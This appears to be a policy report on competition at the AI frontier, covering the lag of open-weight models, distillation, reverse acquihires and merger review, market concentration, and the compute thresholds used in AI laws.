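Epoch also warns that its estimate may be too low. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers work harder at improving scores on the public ones. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compared eight private and nine public benchmarks and found a much longer lag on the private ones. Other estimates cover particular skills. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* covers cyber capabilities and a test of reasoning about photos of half-built IKEA furniture, and Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis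 finds* (2026) reports the UK government's estimate for cyber capabilities.

| What the estimate covers | Source | Lag of the best open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| General capability, lenient rule, January to May 2026 | Epoch AI | 4 months |
| General capability, strict rule, same period | Epoch AI | 6 months |
| Public benchmarks | *How far behind are open models?* | 4 to 6 months |
| Private benchmarks | *How far behind are open models?* | 8 to 10 months |
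| Cyber capabilities, August 2026 | Semafor | 4 to 7 months |
| Furniture assembly, September 2026 | Epoch AI | About 7 months |
| Cyber capabilities, October 2026 | Epoch AI | 6 to 7 months |

A fair summary is that the lag is about half a year, and longer on tests that developers can't see in advance. It doesn't seem to be shrinking steadily. Epoch found an average lag of three months for January 2023 to October 2025, and a lag of four months for early 2026. According to the LessWrong post, the gap was smallest in January 2025, when the Chinese developer DeepSeek released its R1 model.

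A model six months behind can still do valuable work. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judged in August that Z.ai's GLM 5.3 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 could handle many of the coding and agent tasks behind Anthropic's growth. In Epoch's experiments, GLM 5.3 wrote working attacks on six versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each. Customers whose tasks an open-weight model already handles have little reason to pay extra for a model that is six months ahead.

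### How rivals catch up

Rivals learn from the leader's models, from its published research, such as Google's 2017 paper on the transformer, and from its former staff, including those who moved in acquisitions.

In distillation, a developer sends many questions to a stronger model through its ordinary paid service, collects the answers and trains its own model to give similar ones. This can be cheap. A million answers of 5,000 tokens each, at $25 per million tokens, would cost $125,000. The developer gets examples of good work without finding out how the stronger model was trained to produce them.

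A developer that uses distillation, which means training its model on a stronger model's outputs, doesn't get the stronger model's parameters, its training data or the record of what failed during its development. The developer still needs a capable model of its own to train and enough chips to train it. Distillation can shorten a lead, but a developer that relied on it alone would always be behind, because it has to wait until it can use the stronger model.

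Sources disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese developers. In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026) quoted an unnamed US official who said the US government considers distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers told Reuters that distillation was one of several factors. Chinese officials reportedly defended the practice in July as a standard technique. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms forbid customers to use distillation to build competitors, but the technique is common and not in itself illegal.

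Each side has an interest in its answer, and the public data don't settle the question. Bogaart and colleagues report that about 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10% to China. Distillation could explain how Chinese labs stay within months of the frontier with so much less computing power, but so could efficient engineering, published research or a willingness to concentrate scarce chips on a few models. The longer lag on private benchmarks would be expected if models had copied answers without the underlying skill, but training aimed at public tests would produce the same pattern.

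Better evidence would come if American labs managed to block distillation. If the lag then grew from six months to twelve within a year or so, the official's view would look right. If it stayed at six, that would mean the Chinese labs had been relying mostly on something else.

### The case that secrets matter

A secret method gives a lab a moat if rivals can neither discover it nor make up for it by spending more. Its value therefore depends on how much computing it saves and how easily others can work it out.

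Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, tested what kind of knowledge has contributed most to progress in pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published model recipe (the network design and training settings) and a public collection of training text. They trained small models on combinations of the two, such as an old recipe with new data, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks.

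Patel and Han found a twelvefold efficiency gain from newer data and a 3.7-fold gain from newer recipes. The twelvefold gain means that a model trained on 2025 data does as well as one trained on 2019 data with twelve times the compute. The two kinds of improvement worked almost independently, so multiplying them gives a rough combined gain of 44-fold, or nearly a doubling every year.

| | Oldest version | Newest version | Efficiency gain, 2019 to 2025 |
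|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, about 9 billion tokens | Text from across the web, with filters that select what helps a model learn | 12.0-fold |
| Model recipe | GPT-2 | OLMo-2 | 3.7-fold |

Training data is easier to hide than model design. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can see its architecture, but not which text the developer chose or discarded. If most of the gain in capability comes from data, most of what a lab knows could stay hidden even after its model becomes public.

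However, Patel and Han used only public data and recipes, so their twelvefold gain is an example of knowledge that spread. Their work shows that good data saves a lot of computing, but it doesn't show that the labs' private data is better than what anyone can download.

The small scale of the experiments is another limitation. Their largest models used 10^19 FLOP, about a millionth of what Epoch estimates DeepSeek used for its V4 Pro model. Patel and Han think carefully selecting training text may help large models less, because they have the capacity to learn from mediocre text too. They also think the main benefit of better recipes was to make very large training runs possible. Experiments with small models can't measure that benefit, so secrets about recipes could matter more at the frontier than the 3.7-fold figure suggests.

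Anthropic evidently believes its secrets matter. It redacted most of the key evidence from METR's assessment of the company's research. According to METR, Anthropic described the redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other ..."

In November 2026, a committee of the British Parliament asked about the redactions. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, replied on December 4 that the company could not share the redacted material even with the committee. White accepted that this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work.

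Anthropic wanted an independent assessment that people would trust, and withholding information made that harder. This makes its reason for secrecy more believable than an ordinary claim of confidentiality. But Anthropic alone decides what would help its rivals, and it may have withheld more than it needed to. It also didn't indicate whether the information would save rivals a week or a year.

Growth in computing capacity could also reduce a secret's value. Bogaart and colleagues report that the new AI computing capacity added worldwide doubles every nine months. If a secret halves the compute a model needs, a rival whose own compute doubles in nine months could match that model without learning the secret. The leader's compute would be growing too, so the rival might remain behind, but its disadvantage would then come from having fewer chips.

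Labs are more willing to publish how much they have improved than how they did it. In November, OpenAI released the pretraining loss of 13 of its models. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen, so lower is better. Kaplan (2026) responded on the day of White's letter by publishing Anthropic's curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, and noted that labs rarely share such data. Rivals can learn from these curves what is achievable, which may help them decide where to invest, but they still have to find the method.

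### What faster progress does to a lead

Public scores can hide a lead, because labs don't always release their best models. OpenAI's loss figures, which include an internal model, suggest that the frontier is accelerating. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found that the loss on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code had fallen about seven times as fast since early 2026 as it did from 2022 to 2025.

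If rivals speed up as much as the leader does, the leader's advantage in capability can grow even though its lead in time does not. A follower that reaches every level four months after the leader is about 5 points behind when the frontier rises by 14 points a year, and about 9 points behind when it rises by 28. Customers would notice the wider gap more, so the same four-month lead would be worth more money.

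The lead, measured in time, would also grow only if the follower could not speed up. That might happen if AI models do much of the research and the leader keeps its best ones for its own staff. METR found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, which suggests this is possible, but Lorica notes that METR's estimates range from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how one analyses the benchmarks. Each year, a follower working at the old pace would fall behind by about a month of its own progress at the lowest estimate and by almost two years of it at the highest.

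So far, no lab is known to have pulled away from the others in this way. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 came out after the period METR studied, and OpenAI matched it in just over a week.

### Which labs have held the top places

The leader on Epoch's index has changed often, but very few companies have held first place. The table lists models that led in each year. Epoch does not score models from before 2023.

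| Year | Labs in first place | Leading models |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | OpenAI | GPT-4 |
| 2024 | OpenAI, Anthropic | GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, o1-mini, o1 |
| 2025 | OpenAI, Google | o1, o3-pro, GPT-5, GPT-5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 Pro |
| 2026 | OpenAI, Anthropic | GPT-5.4 Pro, GPT-5.5 Pro, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 |

Some of these rankings depend on the version of the index. In the scores Epoch used in May 2026, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro took the lead that February. By June, Epoch had added more results and recalculated the scores, which put Gemini just below a model OpenAI had released two weeks before Gemini. In both versions, the leader came from the same three labs. Those labs were already the main developers of closed models in 2023, when Azoulay and colleagues found that customers were choosing closed models over open ones.

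Further down, the order has changed a great deal. This table ranks labs by their best released model.

| Place | End of 2025 | ECI | Mid-June 2026 | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | OpenAI | 154.7 | OpenAI | 161.3 |
| 2 | Google | 153.4 | Anthropic | 161.0 |
| 3 | Anthropic | 149.6 | Google | 155.1 |
| 4 | xAI (now part of SpaceX) | 147.1 | Meta | 154.6 |
| 5 | DeepSeek | 146.6 | Alibaba | 153.2 |
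| 6 | Moonshot AI | 146.1 | Z.ai | 152.7 |

In under six months, three different labs had moved into fourth, fifth and sixth place. Many of these scores are too close for the exact order to mean much, but this much turnover would be unlikely if there were a strong barrier to getting near the frontier. Meta climbed with an enormous budget, but Moonshot AI and Z.ai are far smaller.

In both lists, the sixth lab was 8.6 points behind the first, or about seven months at the usual pace. Several companies can evidently get that close, and none of the top three can count on staying ahead of the other two for long. The remaining barrier is to entering the top three. It may come from computing power, staff or secrets, and the scores alone can't separate these causes.

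Even that barrier is recent, and Meta challenged it in October 2026 by tying for second on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index. After the November releases, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google again held the top three places.

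## Whether the deals escape merger review and concentrate the frontier

Purchases could help Anthropic, OpenAI and Google keep the top three places by removing startups that might have joined them. Competition authorities usually conduct a merger review of large purchases before they close, and can sue to block harmful ones. But US law does not clearly require companies to report a reverse acquihire, so some of the largest AI deals closed without a review.

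### Which deals companies must report in the United States

Under the Hart-Scott-Rodino (HSR) Act, companies must report a large purchase to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Department of Justice before completing it. They must then usually wait 30 days, which the agencies can extend by asking for more documents. Companies reported 260 deals in November 2026, according to *November HSR reported transactions jump to 260 as fiscal 2027 moves ahead* (Robinson, 2026). The FTC estimates that about 8% of reported deals need further investigation, according to *The HSR rollercoaster*, a guide to the rules by the law firm A&O Shearman. At that rate, about 21 of the 260 would need it.

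In 2026, the Act applies to deals worth more than $133.9 million. For deals worth up to about $535 million, the companies must also be large enough. A startup with few assets may therefore not have to report a sale for $300 million to $400 million, the range of the reported prices for Stainless and Coefficient Bio.

The Act also covers only purchases of voting shares, of assets, and of interests in businesses that aren't corporations, according to another law firm's review, Goodwin's *Antitrust & Competition Technology 1H 2026 Update* (2026).

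| What the buyer gets | Does it count under the Act? |
|---|---|
| Shares with votes | Yes |
| Shares without votes | No, unless they later convert into voting shares |
| Exclusive licence | Usually, because the owner gives up the right to license the technology to others |
| Non-exclusive licence | Generally not |
| Employees who accept new jobs | No |

A reverse acquihire combines the last two rows of the table. Nvidia's deal with Groq was worth about 150 times the basic threshold for a merger filing, yet Nvidia didn't file. Meta's 49% stake in Scale AI has no voting rights, so it also falls outside the main category of shares that companies must report.

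These deals aren't automatically exempt from merger review. Goodwin says it is an open legal question whether a non-exclusive licence combined with targeted hiring amounts to buying "assets". Under a federal rule, the authorities must also ignore any device that companies use to avoid reporting, and judge the deal by its substance. That purpose is hard to prove. The rule would probably apply if a buyer's emails showed that it had wanted the whole company and switched to a licence to avoid review, but probably not if the buyer had only ever wanted five engineers. According to A&O Shearman, the authorities have rarely used the rule.

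A company that doesn't have to report a deal must still obey competition law. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Developments in Hart-Scott-Rodino Merger Review* notes that the authorities can challenge deals after they close, even those below the reporting threshold, though they seldom do. By then it's hard to restore competition, especially if engineers have changed employers, because a court can't order them to go back as it could order a company to sell a factory.

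A late challenge can also fail because the market has changed since the deal. Meta bought Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014. In November 2025, a judge ruled against the FTC's challenge to those purchases, finding that Meta had no monopoly in personal social networking because it now competed with TikTok and YouTube. The FTC appealed in January 2026. AI markets change much faster than social networking did, so a challenge brought years after an AI deal could fail for the same reason.

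### What US authorities have done

The FTC and the Department of Justice began looking at reverse acquihires in 2024. A February 2026 letter from Senator Warren's office lists an FTC investigation of Microsoft's deal with Inflection, an informal FTC inquiry into Amazon's deal with Adept, and a Justice Department investigation of Google's deal with Character.AI. None had led to a case by mid-2026, according to Goodwin.

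On January 16, 2026, FTC Chairman Andrew Ferguson said the agency was beginning to examine acquihires to "make sure they are not an attempt to get around" merger review, according to Bloomberg's *US Is Scrutinizing Big Tech Talent Acquisitions, FTC Chief Says* (2026). The FTC is considering whether companies should have reported some of these deals under existing rules and whether they designed others to avoid reporting, according to WilmerHale's *FTC Eyeing Acquihire Transactions in Tech Industry* (2026). Ferguson said no single rule would fit every deal, and suggested that the FTC might publish guidance and that formal rulemaking might not be the best solution, according to Mintz's *AI Acquihires Under Fire* (2026).

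Ferguson also partly blamed the previous administration, whose hostility to acquisitions had given companies a reason to look for alternatives. The twenty deals in the table at the start of this report fit that explanation. Six of the nine deals from 2024 and 2025 were reverse acquihires, and none of the eleven from 2026 was. But the buyers changed too. Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Meta and Nvidia made all six reverse acquihires, while OpenAI and Anthropic made nine of the eleven deals in 2026. Younger companies may have less reason to fear a merger review. Nvidia is the best test because it made deals in both periods, moving from a reverse acquihire with Groq to a full purchase of Hugging Face.

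In the February 4 letter, Senators Warren, Wyden and Blumenthal called the Scale AI, Windsurf and Groq deals "de facto mergers" and asked the authorities to block or reverse any that broke the law. Their argument is strongest for Groq, because Nvidia already dominates the market for chips that train AI models and the deal strengthened its position in chips that run them. The senators cited a McKinsey forecast that more than half of AI computing will go to running models by 2030.

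In March, the FTC and the Justice Department asked the public whether the current premerger notification rules adequately cover acquihires and licences. Their *Request for Public Comment Regarding Making Improvements to the Premerger Notification* (2026) described deals that leave a startup "intact but not competitively viable". A day later, the FTC's top antitrust official said that reverse acquihires appear designed solely to avoid reporting, according to Koenig's *FTC Antitrust Head Cites Acquihire 'Tension' With Deal Rule* (2026). The acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division called acquihires a "red flag", according to the International Center for Law & Economics' *Acquihires and Antitrust*.

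These statements have not yet changed the rules. The request for comments drew more than 50 responses by its May deadline, according to Haynes Boone's *HSR Update* (2026). The FTC told a court that it expected to propose new rules by the end of 2026, but no proposal had appeared by early December. A proposal would open a public comment period, typically 60 days or more for a rule of this importance, according to DLA Piper (2026). A&O Shearman expects new rules to take effect in early to mid-2028, about four years after Microsoft's deal with Inflection.

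The FTC will also have to justify the cost. In February 2026, a federal court in Texas threw out a longer reporting form that the FTC had introduced a year earlier. The court objected that the FTC couldn't name one illegal merger from 46 years that the form would have stopped, and that every company would bear the cost although few deals needed investigation. A rule limited to reverse acquihires would affect far fewer companies, but the FTC would still need evidence that such deals cause harm, and it has not yet brought a case that could provide any.

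The FTC has a precedent for a narrow rule. In 2013 it changed which transfers of drug patent rights companies must report, and the change took effect 16 months after the FTC proposed it. A similar rule could cover a licence to AI technology when the buyer also hires, say, half of the startup's technical staff. Companies could respond by hiring 49%, so the FTC would still need its rule against avoidance.

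Some states have introduced their own reporting laws, but these don't cover deals that require no federal merger filing. Washington and Colorado require companies that make a federal filing to send the state a copy, and California will do so from 2027.

The authorities still sue over ordinary mergers. In November 2026, the FTC and 13 states sued to stop the veterinary supplier Covetrus from buying a competitor, MWI, for $3.5 billion. That deal was less than a fifth the size of Nvidia's deal with Groq.

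### Britain, Germany and the European Union

European authorities have been more willing to treat a reverse acquihire as a merger. In September 2024, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority treated Microsoft's deal with Inflection as one, although Microsoft disputed its power to review the deal. British law covers the transfer of all or part of a business, and the authority decided that Inflection's team, with its know-how and the licence, qualified. It then cleared the deal because Inflection was a weak competitor.

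Germany's Federal Cartel Office also decided in November 2024 that the deal was a merger, but could not review it because Inflection did too little business in Germany.

The European Commission took the same view of the deal but never ruled on it. Inflection's sales were too small for an automatic EU review, so seven member states asked the Commission to review it. In September 2024, the EU's highest court ruled in a case about the biotech companies Illumina and Grail that countries can't refer deals they have no power to review themselves. The seven states then withdrew their requests.

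Some countries have since relied on laws that let them call in small deals for review. Italy did this with Nvidia's purchase of Run:ai, a startup whose software divides work among AI chips, and referred the case to the European Commission. Nvidia challenged the referral, and an EU court heard the case in March 2026. If Nvidia wins, the Commission will find it harder to review purchases of startups with small sales.

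In April 2026, the Commission published draft guidelines that would affect AI deals. Under them, it would consider whether a merger lets a company hold down wages, even if customers suffer no harm. This is the monopsony problem that Bar-Isaac and colleagues model. The Commission would also examine minority stakes and deals that make a dominant company harder to challenge.

The draft also contains an "innovation shield", under which the Commission would in principle not object to purchases of startups and small research companies that meet certain conditions. One is that the buyer is neither the largest company in the market nor a "gatekeeper", the EU's label for certain very large technology platforms. Google and Meta are gatekeepers and could not use the shield, but a smaller lab might. This would help challengers make the purchases they need to compete with the largest companies. But guidelines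 affect only how the Commission judges a deal, so they would not bring more reverse acquihires to its attention.

### What the concentration index leaves out

When authorities do review a merger, they often start with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which measures how concentrated a market is. It is the sum of the squares of the companies' percentage market shares. A market with one company scores 10,000, and a market with many tiny companies scores close to zero.

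Suppose five labs have shares of 30%, 28%, 20%, 12% and 10%:

30² + 28² + 20² + 12² + 10² = 2,328

An index of 2,328 means the market is as concentrated as one with about 4.3 companies of equal size (10,000 ÷ 2,328). When two companies merge, the index rises by twice the product of their percentage shares. If the fourth lab buys the fifth, the index rises by 240 (2 × 12 × 10), to 2,568.

The 2023 US merger guidelines treat a market that scores above 1,800 on the Herfindahl-Hirschman index as highly concentrated, and presume that a merger there is harmful if it adds more than 100 points. The guidelines survived the change of administration, according to *M&A Review in the AI Era* (2026), a paper from The App Association, an industry group. The authorities would therefore presume that a merger of the two smallest labs was harmful, and the labs would have to show otherwise.

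A startup without sales has a market share of zero. If the largest lab, with a 30 percent share, buys it, the concentration index rises by 2 × 30 × 0 = 0, whether the startup was about to fail or about to overtake everyone.

To see what this can hide, suppose the startup would have won 10% of the market, taking customers from the five labs in proportion to their market shares. Each lab would then keep 90% of its share.

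| Situation | Index |
|---|---|
| Five labs today | 2,328 |
| The fourth lab buys the fifth | 2,568 |
| Any lab buys a startup without sales | 2,328 |
| The startup stays independent and wins 10% | About 1,986 |
| The largest lab buys the startup, and its product wins the same 10% | About 2,526 |

The purchase makes the future market about 540 points more concentrated than it would otherwise have been, more than twice the effect of merging the two smallest labs. But most startups never win 10% of a market. If this one had a 5% chance of doing so, the average effect would be only 27 points, and the chance would have to be about 19% for the average to reach 100. An authority therefore has to judge how likely the startup was to succeed, which the index doesn't measure.

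The result also depends on which market the authority chooses, because market shares would differ between coding tools, consumer chatbots and access to models for developers. Sales figures understate the competition from open-weight models, since a company that runs one on its own computers may pay the model's developer nothing.

The index also treats two companies as fully independent even if one owns part of the other or supplies it. Amazon owns a large stake in Anthropic and sells it computing capacity. SpaceX leases computing capacity to Anthropic while selling a competing model. Including these relationships would give a better picture. Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) built a public database of them in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*. They started with 36 model developers, searched for news and company announcements from November 2022 onwards, and used a language model to extract the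 relationships from more than 13,000 documents. The database covers about 9,700 organisations.

The database can show, for example, that two competing labs depend on the same chip supplier, or that money passes from one company to another and back. But it contains only what companies and journalists have made public. It is also most complete for the developers Cen and colleagues started with, so those companies will look more central than they would in a neutral sample.

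### Economies of scale

The AI market could become concentrated even without acquisitions. Korinek and Vipra argue in *Concentrating Intelligence* (2025) that large economies of scale push it toward concentration. A lab must pay to train a model before it can serve any customers, and can then spread that cost over everyone who uses it.

Suppose a lab spends $5 billion on developing a model, and serving each customer costs another $50 a year. If the model lasts a year, the cost per customer is:

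- with 100 million customers: $50 + $50 = $100
- with 20 million customers: $250 + $50 = $300

The smaller lab would have to charge three times as much to break even. It would probably lose customers, which would raise its cost per customer further. Korinek and Vipra also point to economies of scope, since a lab can use the same model in many products. They warn that the market could tip towards one company, although they describe the current competition as fierce.

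Catching up can cost less than leading, which weakens the argument about scale. If a follower with 20 million customers can match the leader's model half a year later for $1 billion, it spends $50 per customer. Open-weight models have stayed about half a year behind the best closed ones, which suggests that followers can avoid much of the leader's spending. The advantage of scale is largest for customers who need the newest model immediately.

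On this account, purchases that bring customers matter most for concentration. SpaceX can spread the cost of training Grok over Cursor's users as well as its own. A lab that hires nine engineers gains customers only if the engineers improve its products.

Buying suppliers could also increase a company's power. Cen and colleagues, citing Korinek and Vipra, note that a company that controls a scarce resource, such as chips, can set the price for everyone who depends on it. Nvidia's deal with Groq raises this concern more directly than the labs' purchases of developer tools, because most labs already depend on Nvidia.

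### Where AI staff go

If acquisitions were concentrating talent, a growing share of AI staff should be moving to a few companies. *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) looked for this pattern in about 535 million employment records from 58 countries, covering 2010 to 2022.

They classed a job as AI-related if its title or description contained a term from a list. They counted one move to the new employer each time someone left such a job for another company. They built separate networks of these moves for the United States, Europe and Southeast Asia, and compared each with moves by other kinds of staff.

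| | AI staff | Other staff |
|---|---|---|
| Share of moves that went to the top tenth of companies, 2010 | 55.8% | About 83% |
| Same share, 2022 | 73.0% | About 83% |
| US companies at the centre of the network that stayed there the next year | 72.6% | 90.5% |
| Other US companies that joined the centre each year | 3.6% | 1.1% |

AI hiring became much more concentrated, but even in 2022 it was less concentrated than other hiring. Part of the rise may have happened because AI became an ordinary kind of work, which large companies hire for in large numbers.

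Companies that had already hired many AI staff attracted new ones more easily. By the study's estimate for the United States, a company with twice as many past AI hires as another could expect about 2.06 times as many new ones (2^1.046). For other staff, the figure was about 1.95 times (2^0.965). The difference is small in any one year but adds up as the larger company keeps hiring.

Yet the leading companies changed more often in AI than elsewhere. Li and colleagues define the centre of hiring as the top tenth of companies by PageRank, which scores companies higher when they hire from other high-scoring companies. Each year, more than a quarter of the US companies at the centre of AI hiring dropped out of it. Rankings of model capability show a similar mixture, with the same three labs at the top and frequent changes below them.

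This study is only indirect evidence about frontier labs. Its data end in 2022, before any of the deals in this report, so it can't show their effects. The top tenth is also a large group, since the US network alone contains 2,255 companies. In 2022 the ten most central US companies included Walmart and General Motors, which employ many AI specialists but don't train frontier models. A few hundred researchers could move to three labs without changing these figures much.

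### From buying companies to investing in them

Counting acquisitions alone can also give the wrong impression of a company's influence. *Google's hidden empire* (Blankertz, Rock and Shaxson, 2025) uses PitchBook data to compare the purchases and investments of five large technology companies. Google's purchases fell from 39 in 2014 to 3 in 2024, while its investments grew, reaching 743 in 2022 and staying above 600 a year afterwards. PitchBook lists 5,899 Google investments through 2024, compared with 2,246 for Microsoft and 1,096 for Amazon.

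Blankertz and colleagues argue that Google has gained influence over thousands of companies without attracting the authorities' attention. By their count, the European Commission has reviewed only four of Google's more than 250 acquisitions since 2004. It did not review the purchase of DeepMind, whose researchers later developed Gemini.

Google has less control over startups than its number of investments suggests. Google for Startups made 57.8% of the investments between 2015 and 2024, and PitchBook counts help such as mentoring or office space as an investment, though Google often gets no shares in return. A startup that receives free cloud credits may keep using Google's cloud out of habit, but Google can't tell it what to build or stop it from selling itself to Microsoft. The figures also cover every industry, and a $10,000 grant counts the same as a stake worth billions.

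The study does support the narrower point that authorities counting only acquisitions would see Google pulling back in 2024, even though it made a $2.7 billion deal with Character.AI that year. The FTC has collected better data before. For a study published in 2021, it required five technology companies to list their unreported deals from 2010 to 2019, and they listed 819.

### Do buyouts create more rivals or fewer?

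Founders and investors take more risks if they expect that a large company may buy their startup. Suppose that starting a lab costs investors $200 million, and that it has a 5% chance of becoming a successful rival worth $3 billion. The average return is $150 million, so they won't invest. If there is also a 30% chance that the lab fails to become a rival but sells for $300 million, the average return rises by $90 million to $240 million, and the investment makes sense.

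Windsurf's investors reportedly made a large profit, which probably encouraged other investors. Even a partial refund, like the one Inflection's investors got, makes a risky investment less frightening.

The same buyers may also remove the few startups that would have succeeded. Suppose the hope of a sale leads investors to fund 100 startups, of which five would become serious rivals, and large companies buy half of those five early, leaving 2.5 on average. If the authorities banned such sales and the success rate stayed the same, there would be three rivals if investors still funded 60 startups, and two if they funded only 40. In this example, allowing buyouts leaves more rivals only if it more than doubles the number of startups that investors fund.

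Nobody has published that number for AI labs, and it probably differs between kinds of startup. A developer-tools company can start with a few million dollars, and its founders might go ahead without expecting to sell the company. A lab that trains large models needs hundreds of millions or more, and investors may insist on a way to recover some of that money.

Employees who leave large labs also start competitors. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021, and it now competes with OpenAI for first place. Former Google and OpenAI employees also founded Inflection, Adept and Character.AI. A researcher who joins a large company through a deal may later leave to start a competitor too, as David Luan could after leaving Amazon. In August 2026, Jeff Dean and Oriol Vinyals were leaving Google to start a company.

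Large companies sometimes rehire people who left to found startups, as Google did for a time with Noam Shazeer. When a startup loses its founders early, nobody finds out whether it could have reached the frontier.

The three startups that trained their own large models and lost their founders in 2024 were struggling to pay for training or would soon have needed far more money. These deals therefore probably did not remove a fourth lab from the top, though each removed a team that might have tried again with new investors. Economies of scale more convincingly explain why only three labs have led since 2023.

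Reverse acquihires may also discourage people from working for startups. Employees often accept lower pay in exchange for shares, which they earn gradually. Suppose an employee has been promised 0.1% of a startup and has earned half of it. If a buyer purchases the whole company for $1 billion, the full 0.1% is worth $1 million, although the buyer may pay the unearned half only if the employee stays.

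In a reverse acquihire at the same price, the buyer might spend $500 million on pay for the people it hires and $500 million on the licence. If the startup passes the licence fee on to its shareholders, an employee with 0.05% whom the buyer doesn't hire gets $250,000. Any shares the employee hasn't yet earned are now in a company that has lost its leaders. A startup can be more generous to its staff, but they can't count on it. If employees start asking for higher salaries instead of shares, founding a startup will become more expensive.

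### Data that would show the effect on competition

Researchers could test how purchases affect entry by comparing fields of AI in which a large company had just made a purchase with similar fields in which none had. They would count the startups founded and the money raised in each over the following three years. The comparison would have to account for large companies buying in fields that are already popular, where more startups would have appeared anyway.

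Measuring the effect on staff would require extending the employment study to 2026 and narrowing it to people who have helped train a frontier model. It could follow the founders and engineers in each deal and record how many later started companies or joined a competitor. If most of them stayed with the large labs and fewer new labs appeared, the concern about concentration would look stronger.

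The authorities can best collect the rest. The FTC could repeat its study of unreported deals, include licences and group hiring, and record the price, the number of people hired, and how the startup divided the money between investors and staff. It could also ask for the documents in which each buyer compared a licence with a full purchase. Those would show whether the buyer rejected a purchase to avoid merger review or because it had no use for the rest of the company.

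## Whether training compute still tracks capability

Merger reporting requirements depend on a deal's price and form, while laws on the most capable AI models depend on training compute, the number of operations used to train a model. On December 4, 2026, Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it had released that year were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, the threshold for California's law. Some of those models were at the frontier.

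### Why lawmakers chose compute

Ideally, a safety law would apply to models with dangerous abilities, but developers can't be sure what a model will be able to do until they have trained it, and even then their tests may miss something. Training compute is easier for a law to use. Epoch AI, in an essay written with contributors to a Google DeepMind policy newsletter, notes that developers decide roughly how much compute to use before training starts, that auditors can check the amount afterwards, and that it can be compared across companies.

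A developer planning a model with 500 billion parameters and 34 trillion training tokens can estimate its training compute by multiplying the two numbers together and then by six. The result is about 10^26 FLOP, so the developer knows before renting any chips that the model will be close to California's threshold.

A compute threshold also spares small developers, since a university or young startup won't reach 10^26 FLOP by accident. An H100 chip can perform about 10^15 operations per second, and a training run might get 40% of that in practice. At that rate, reaching 10^26 FLOP would take about 69 million chip-hours, or roughly $140 million at $2 an hour.

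This approach assumes that more training compute produces a more capable model. Epoch AI considers that reasonable for the period when the EU drafted its AI Act. At that time, pretraining made up 90% to 99% of training compute, and more pretraining consistently gave better results.

### What the laws count

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must then test the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. These duties began in August 2025. A developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the European Commission can classify a model below the threshold as a systemic risk for other reasons, such as its number of users.

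California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) sets its threshold ten times higher. It calls a model trained with more than 10^26 operations a "frontier model" and a company that trains one a "frontier developer". A frontier developer is a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, according to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*.

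When measuring training compute, the EU and California both include fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as pretraining. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of examples. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, and training strengthens the behavior that earned high scores. The EU and California differ over synthetic data, which is training material written by other models.

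| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 10^25 | 10^26 |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Included | Included |
| Generating synthetic data | Included | Not mentioned |
| Later changes by the same developer | Included | Included if they are material |
| Company size | No test | Extra duties above $500 million in revenue |

Counting the compute used to generate synthetic data can change whether a law applies. Suppose a developer trains a model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP, partly on 5 trillion tokens written by a larger model with 500 billion parameters. Writing a token takes about two operations per parameter, so generating the data takes another 5 × 10^24 FLOP. The total of 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP is above the EU's threshold, although the training run alone is below it.

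Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that the state's compute count includes both the original training run and any later material modifications. If a lab trains a model with 6 × 10^25 operations and then releases three updates that each add 1.5 × 10^25, the third update brings the total to 1.05 × 10^26. That version is a frontier model, even though no single run reached the threshold.

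New York's RAISE Act also uses a threshold of 10^26 operations. The bill passed in June 2025 also covered some models distilled from a frontier model, but the governor signed it that December on the basis of amendments that moved it closer to California's law. It was due to take effect in January 2027. Illinois has also passed a law on frontier models, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

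### Anthropic's disclosure

Anthropic co-founders Kaplan and Sam McCandlish gave the compute figures on the day the company published its pretraining loss. McCandlish wrote that people often overestimate how much compute Claude models need. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026) reports that most of the models released in 2026 used fewer than 10^26 operations, and many used far fewer.

Kaplan said better algorithms had contributed more to recent gains than additional compute had. He expected a lab could stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10^26 operations in one training run, even if it did not limit the speed of its research. Labs would still need enormous amounts of compute for experiments, which a count of the operations used to train a single model does not include.

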